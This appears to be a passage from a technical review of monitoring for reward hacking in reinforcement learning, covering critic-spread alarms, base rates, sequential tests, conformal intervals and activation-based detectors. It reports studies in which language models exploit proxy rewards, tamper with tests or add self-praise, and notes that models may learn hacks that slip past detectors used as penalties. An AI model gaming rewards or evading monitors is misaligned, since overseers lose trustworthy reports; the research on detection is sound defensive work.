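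The choice of representation and distance measure also matters. Outliers in an ordinary reward model's internal representation did not reliably correspond to hacks, and in a test with Llama 2, neither Euclidean nor cosine distance clearly separated hacked answers from other answers.

InfoRM also did well as a source of reward. In GPT-4's comparisons of Llama 2 policies on helpfulness prompts, the InfoRM policy won 49.2% of the time against one trained on an ensemble average, lost 15.3% and tied the rest. But on harmlessness prompts with Qwen2.5, it won 29.7% and lost 37.8% against an ordinary reward model with a KL penalty. With an added penalty for distance from the original codes, InfoRM won more often than it lost.

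Distance from the reference distribution can reveal an exploit that every reward model scores highly, which disagreement between the models can't. But it can also flag a real improvement, as can Pan and colleagues' comparison with a trusted policy. It could also miss a hack that was already common before reinforcement learning, since the reference distribution would include those answers.

### Rare, extreme errors

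The width of the error distribution across outputs can be a poor guide to the danger from optimisation, because optimisation shifts the policy towards the outputs with the highest scores. For a reward r and a KL penalty β, the optimal policy gives each output its original probability multiplied by exp(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that errors in the proxy reward therefore have an exponential effect on the policy.

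Suppose almost all of a language model's outputs have a true reward of 1 and the proxy scores them correctly. One output in 10,000 is gibberish with a true reward of 0, but the proxy gives it 20. The optimal policy produces gibberish about 1% of the time with β = 4, 57% with β = 2, and 99.99% with β = 1.

Across the original outputs, the standard deviation of the proxy's error is 0.2, and its interquartile range is zero. If each output instead received its correct score plus or minus 1, depending on a fair coin toss, the standard deviation of the error would be five times larger. But good and bad outputs would be equally likely to benefit, so the error would not change how often the optimal policy produces each level of quality.

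The rule for combining an ensemble also matters when errors are extreme. If nine of ten reward models score the gibberish at 0 and one scores it at 20, the average is 2, which is higher than the correct score of 1 for ordinary outputs. The exact effective reward with β = 1 is about 0.1, so the penalty puts the gibberish back below ordinary outputs. If all ten models score the gibberish at 20, no rule for combining their scores can correct the error.

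The same problem affects a program that picks the best of K outputs. If the errors have a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the expected largest error is at most √(2 log K), or 3.7 for 1,000 outputs and 5.3 for a million. If the distribution is heavy-tailed, and the probability of an error larger than t falls as 1/t³, the largest error grows roughly as the cube root of K, from about 10 for 1,000 outputs to about 100 for a million. The variance of this heavy-tailed distribution is finite, so measuring it would not reveal how quickly the largest error grows with K.

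Heavy tails can also make the effective-reward formula unusable, because the average of exp(−r/β) can be infinite if very low rewards are too common in the predicted distribution for an output. Hahami and colleagues suggest using CVaR in such cases.

Reward-model training may not prevent extreme errors. Monteiro Paes and colleagues argue that the gap between proxy and true reward can grow without limit even when a model fits the Bradley–Terry comparisons perfectly. They didn't run experiments on reward hacking, so their paper doesn't show how often such errors occur in practice.

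Putting fixed limits on the scores let Afrin and Shihab derive a guarantee without assuming Gaussian errors, but it was too loose to be useful on the mathematics problems. They had 80 pairs of answers for estimating the error variance, and estimate that they would need about 100,000 for adequate precision.

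## Turning the spread into an alarm

To use a critic's spread as an alarm, an operator has to choose a statistic, establish its normal range, combine readings over time, set a threshold, and decide what to do when a reading crosses it.

The statistic should match the outcome the operator fears. For a rare disaster, the standard deviation is better than the interquartile range. The normal range should depend on the state, since a standard deviation of 2 is ordinary before the gamble in the earlier table but unusual before the safe action. One approach is to record the spread in many familiar states, group them by predicted mean and by step within the episode, and convert each new reading to a percentile within its group. This also corrects for some of the critic's consistent errors, such as IQN's overstated spread on the simulated robots.

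### The base rate

Suppose 1% of states are abnormal, and an alarm catches 80% of them but also goes off in 5% of normal states. Among 10,000 states, it catches 80 of the 100 abnormal states and gives 495 false alarms in the 9,900 normal ones. Only 80 of the 575 alarms, or about 14%, come from abnormal states.

Catching all 100 abnormal states would raise this share only to 17%, whereas cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% instead would raise it to 45%.

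A high AUROC doesn't rule out this problem. If normal and abnormal readings follow bell curves of equal width, an alarm with these rates has an AUROC of 0.96, which is about what the novelty detector ACTI averaged.

### Pooling readings over an episode

Averaging several readings cancels some of the noise. The table assumes that 1% of episodes are abnormal from start to finish, that the readings follow the same bell curves, and that the operator adjusts the threshold to keep catching 80% of abnormal episodes.

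| Readings averaged | Correlation between successive readings | Equivalent independent readings | False-alarm rate | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 1 | 5% | 14% |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 0.002% | 99.8% |
| 100 | 0.98 | 1.8 | 0.7% | 54% |

Four independent readings nearly eliminate false alarms, but successive states in an episode are rarely independent. In the last row, the correlation between readings falls to 0.82 at ten steps apart and 0.36 at fifty. It takes about 340 such readings to match four independent ones. Correlations can last this long in practice. In *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Greenberg and Mannor (2020) found that rewards on the simulated robot HalfCheetah stayed correlated for hundreds of steps.

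Pooling also has two limits, however many readings it uses. If the critic makes the same error in every state of an episode, averaging doesn't reduce it. And if only 10 of 100 readings are abnormal, averaging shrinks the signal to a tenth of its size, so a short window may work better than a whole episode.

### Checking at every step

An alarm that checks every step has many chances to go off by accident. With a 5% false-alarm rate per check and 100 independent checks, the chance of at least one false alarm in a normal episode is 99.4%.

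Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, solve this by recording the highest reading in each of a set of normal episodes and setting the threshold near the top of these maxima. With 59 normal episodes, a threshold at the largest maximum gives 95% confidence that at most 5% of future normal episodes will set off the alarm. Lowering the 5% to 1% at the same confidence requires 299 episodes. Correlation within an episode does not invalidate this guarantee, because each episode contributes only one number. However, future normal episodes must resemble the recorded ones.

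An alarm designed to limit false alarms can miss many failures. Sadhuka and colleagues tested language-model agents on the HotpotQA question set, with a second model estimating after each step whether the agent would succeed. With the false-alarm limit at 40%, an alarm based on the latest estimate caught 36% of failures, with a false-alarm rate of 12%. Their full method calculates how much more likely the whole sequence of estimates is in a failed episode than in a successful one. It caught 78% of failures, with a false-alarm rate of 31%. But it needs labelled failures to learn from, and an operator watching for an unknown exploit doesn't have them.

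### Comparing predicted and realised returns

Another kind of alarm compares the return with the prediction once the return is known. Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, describe the standard test, which they apply to weather forecasts. It finds each outcome's position in its predicted distribution, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. If the predictions are right, these positions are uniformly distributed, so a tenth of outcomes fall below the 0.1 quantile and half below the median.

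An outcome with a large probability covers a range of positions, and the test picks one of them at random. For the gamble that returns −1.5 or 2.5, a return of −1.5 gets a random position between 0 and 0.5. Arnold and colleagues give a version of the test for forecasts that consist only of quantiles, like those of QR-DQN. This version uses upper and lower limits on the position.

A histogram of the positions shows what kind of error the critic makes. The predicted spread is too small if the positions pile up at both ends and too large if they bunch in the middle. If most fall on one side, the predicted mean is too high or too low. Many critics, such as IQN on HalfCheetah, would fail the test even under normal conditions, so an operator would first have to correct the predictions or record what the histogram normally looks like.

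Arnold and colleagues also show how to repeat the test after every outcome without inflating the false-alarm rate. Suppose an operator starts with a stake of 1 and bets before each episode that the return will fall in the lower half of the predicted distribution. A win multiplies the stake by 1.5, and a loss multiplies it by 0.5. If the predictions are right, wins and losses are equally likely, so the stake doesn't grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. If icy roads push every return into the lower half, the stake passes 20 after eight episodes.

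This test can therefore catch the change in dynamics that the critic's spread misses when the critic's inputs look normal, but only after a delay. With γ = 0.99, about 300 steps must pass before the observed rewards cover 95% of the return's total weight, and an accident could easily happen first. Testing at every step doesn't give 300 times as much evidence as testing once every 300 steps, because the returns from neighbouring steps share almost all their rewards.

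Checking shorter predictions reduces the delay. The robot agent in *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) predicts its next few observations and rewards, compares them with what happens, and flags an error more than three standard deviations from the recent average. It uses both kinds of error because reward errors can be sparse or late, and observation errors don't show whether the change affects the task.

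None of these comparisons detects a well-learned exploit. A critic trained on the lagoon loop predicts a return of 100, and the boat receives 100. For an exploit with random rewards, such as the scoring glitch, a well-trained critic predicts the right probabilities, so the positions are uniform. The test might go off when the agent first discovers the exploit and earns more than predicted, but a legitimate discovery would have the same effect.

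### Conformal intervals for the return

*Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* applies conformal prediction to tasks that never end, where no recording contains a full return. Its method adds up the real rewards for k steps and uses a random draw from the learned return distribution for the rest. It then finds the distance from the predicted mean that covers 90% of these approximate returns. The interval for a new state extends that distance on each side of its predicted mean.

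In two small simulated environments, these intervals contained close to 90% of returns for every k from 1 to 5, while intervals taken directly from the learned quantiles contained too few. Both environments used γ = 0.8, which makes the problem easier. In the paper's bound on the shortfall in coverage, the term for errors in the learned distribution is proportional to √(γᵏ), so using five real rewards reduces it by 43% when γ = 0.8 but by only 2.5% when γ = 0.99.

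The intervals in these experiments are also equally wide in every state, because the method adds the same distance everywhere. Their width therefore can't serve as an alarm, but a return outside the interval could.

In *Will My Robot Achieve My Goals?* (Guyer and Dietterich, 2022), the user specifies an acceptable range for the total reward at a fixed time, and the method estimates the probability that the total will be within that range. If this probability falls below a limit such as 0.99, the system alerts the user, who might send reinforcements in the strategy game StarCraft 2 or ask for a larger budget in a simulated programme to control invasive species.

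The method's conformal correction uses the same positions as the calibration test. If the critic predicts a 5% chance of falling below the acceptable range, but the outcome landed in the lowest 5% of its predicted distribution in 30 of 200 recorded cases, the corrected chance is about 15%. In experiments in both domains, the corrected probabilities were well calibrated.

This is often a more useful alarm than the spread. When the ball in Breakout is already lost, the correct spread is zero, but the probability of reaching a higher score is also zero, so the alarm goes off. Like other conformal guarantees, this one holds only on average. It also requires new cases to come from the same distribution as the recorded ones, so it no longer holds when the dynamics change. If the user defines the goal in terms of proxy reward, an exploit that reaches the goal counts as success.

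### Sequential tests on rewards

An operator can also test whether rewards have dropped, without using predictions. Greenberg and Mannor do this for trained agents with fixed policies. Their test gives less weight to steps where the reward normally varies a lot, and accounts for correlations between steps.

Suppose an episode has two independent steps whose rewards have variances of 1 and 100, and a fault lowers both rewards by 1. The sum falls by 2, which is only 0.2 of its standard deviation. If the test instead weights each reward by one over its variance, the weighted sum falls by about one of its standard deviations, so the fault is easier to detect. In Pendulum, the variance of the reward differed between steps by up to five orders of magnitude.

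To set the threshold, Greenberg and Mannor simulate runs of 30 or 50 normal episodes by drawing whole recorded episodes at random. They record the most extreme test result in each run and choose the threshold that 5% of these runs cross. In new tests on Pendulum, HalfCheetah and a simulated humanoid, the false-alarm rate was close to 5% per run.

The weighted tests detected every increase in the penalty for movement in Pendulum, usually within a few episodes. A test on the plain average never detected one, even when the penalty was three times its normal size. The weighted tests did worse when a longer pole slightly raised the rewards at the most heavily weighted steps while lowering others. Running three different tests in parallel gave reasonable results in every scenario.

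These tests detect falling rewards, so they would miss an exploit that keeps the proxy reward high. But the method works for any signal recorded in episodes, which would include the critic's spread at each step.

Tests that assume there are no correlations can fail badly. Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, monitored the errors of a forecasting system with a sequential test that has a 5% false-alarm guarantee. The guarantee requires exchangeable readings, meaning that shuffling their order wouldn't change their probabilities. The alarm went off in at most 1 of 60 runs on artificial data with this property, but in all 135 runs on real data without added contamination.

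The real data might have contained genuine changes, but the system's own adjustments and correlations between successive readings could also set off the alarm. On artificial data with no drift, the alarm went off in all 60 runs when it monitored a system that was adjusting itself. An operator who monitors the spread of a critic that is still learning would create a similar loop. They should count the alarms in normal runs before relying on any theoretical false-alarm rate.

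### Scoring a sample of episodes for true reward

To find a well-learned exploit, designers have to measure something other than the proxy. They usually can't score every episode for true reward, but they can use human raters or a more expensive evaluation to score a random sample.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, with an AI judge as the source of reward. A second judge added a bonus whenever an answer contained a chosen feature, such as self-praise. The first judge's score plus the bonus was the proxy reward, and the first judge's score alone stood in for true reward. In six of eight settings, the proxy kept rising while the first judge's score levelled off or fell. The researchers dated the start of hacking by the gap between the proxy and the first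 judge's score and by how often the rewarded feature appeared. The start ranged from step 68 to step 478.

The researchers had both scores for every sampled answer, but an operator would have to decide how many to score both ways. If the usual average true reward is known, detecting a fall of half a standard deviation 80% of the time, with a 5% false-alarm rate, takes about 25 scored episodes. Detecting a fall of a tenth of a standard deviation takes about 620. Rare exploits are also easy to miss. If 1% of episodes contain one, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of including none.

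The operator could spend part of the budget on episodes with an unusual spread. The rest should go to a random sample, since the spread may look normal during an exploit.

### Detectors that read activations or text

Researchers have trained detectors on labelled examples of reward hacking by language models. The labels supply information that isn't in the proxy reward, so Everitt and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply to these detectors as it does to the spread.

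*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected 173,561 attempts by Qwen3-8B to solve programming problems, with prompts that allowed shortcuts such as changing the tests. Another language model labelled most of the attempts. The detector reads Qwen3-8B's activations, the internal numbers it computes while writing, and can also use simple features of the finished code. The table gives the AUROC for separating shortcuts from honest attempts at the same problem.

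| Detector | Evidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| HACKTRACE, combined | Activations and code features | 0.997 |
| HACKTRACE, activations only | Activations | 0.987 |
| Simple classifier | Code features | 0.985 |
| CodeBERT, a fine-tuned language model | Text | 0.969 |
| TF-IDF, based on word frequencies | Text | 0.953 |
| Qwen3-8B, asked to judge | Text | 0.785 |

The combined detector caught 99% of shortcuts with a false-alarm rate of 1%. But without prompts that allowed shortcuts, only 0.9% of attempts contained one. If the detector kept the same rates on those attempts, only about 47% of its alarms would flag actual shortcuts.

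Accuracy also fell in unfamiliar settings. When Jiang and colleagues left test tampering out of the training data, the AUROC for detecting it was 0.76–0.82. On a different set of programming tasks, one version of the activation detector scored 0.917. Another version, which had done better on the original tasks, scored 0.634.

Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, trained a detector on activations from models fine-tuned either on ordinary examples or entirely on reward hacking. They tested it on models fine-tuned on mixtures of the two. The detector scores each token and flags the answer if the average score is at least 0.5. They measured its F1 score, which combines the share of hacks caught with the share of alarms that are real, using GPT-4o's judgements as the reference. The score was between 0.76 and 0.95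 across three model families.

A detector can also be trained before a model starts hacking. In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) had a separate language model write examples of hacking and honest solutions. They trained their detector on the activations that these texts produced in GPT-OSS-20B, which hardly ever hacked. After reinforcement learning had made the model hack often, the unchanged detector picked out hacking tokens with an AUROC of 0.995. Among 553 responses, it flagged every hacked one and gave 14 false alarms, ten of them on responses that contained reasoning about exploits. The researchers knew in advance which weaknesses the model might exploit, so the test doesn't show how well the detector would find an unexpected kind of hack.

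A detector can find a gradual change from text if it compares different stages of training. Wang and colleagues gave a language-model agent the training prompts, answers and proxy scores, but not the first judge's separate scores. The better of the agent's two versions found the start of hacking in all six runs, with an average error of 20 steps. Monitors that read the model's reasoning one step at a time missed the hacking in three of the six runs. Because every run contained hacking, this comparison doesn't measure false alarms.

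Any of these signals can lose its value as an alarm if developers also use it as a training penalty, because the model may learn to hack in ways the signal doesn't detect.

### Responding to an alarm

The right threshold depends on how much loss the response itself causes. In the base-rate example, there are about six false alarms for every real one, so a response is worthwhile only if the loss it prevents when the alarm is real is more than seven times the loss it causes each time. Briefly slowing a vehicle might meet that standard when shutting down a factory wouldn't.

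Requiring a second check to confirm each alarm can make a resource-intensive response more practical. If the two checks have the same error rates and their errors are independent, 72% of the alarms raised by both are real, but only 64% of abnormal states trigger both. A second statistic from the same critic would probably share many of the first one's errors, so ensemble disagreement or a transition model would be a better choice.

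Automatic responses to alarms need their own tests. In Han and Qu's forecasting system, each alarm made the system adapt more strongly. During one disturbance, repeated alarms kept this stronger adaptation active, and the forecasting error rose to 12 times its level without the alarm system. A simpler component that limited the influence of extreme errors provided most of the benefit, although it had no statistical guarantee.

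The response should also depend on which failure the operator suspects. In an unfamiliar state, a tested fallback policy can take over, as in the simulated truck, while the agent collects more data. Human review makes more sense for a suspected exploit, because further training on the same proxy would give the agent more practice at the exploit and help the critic predict its return more accurately.
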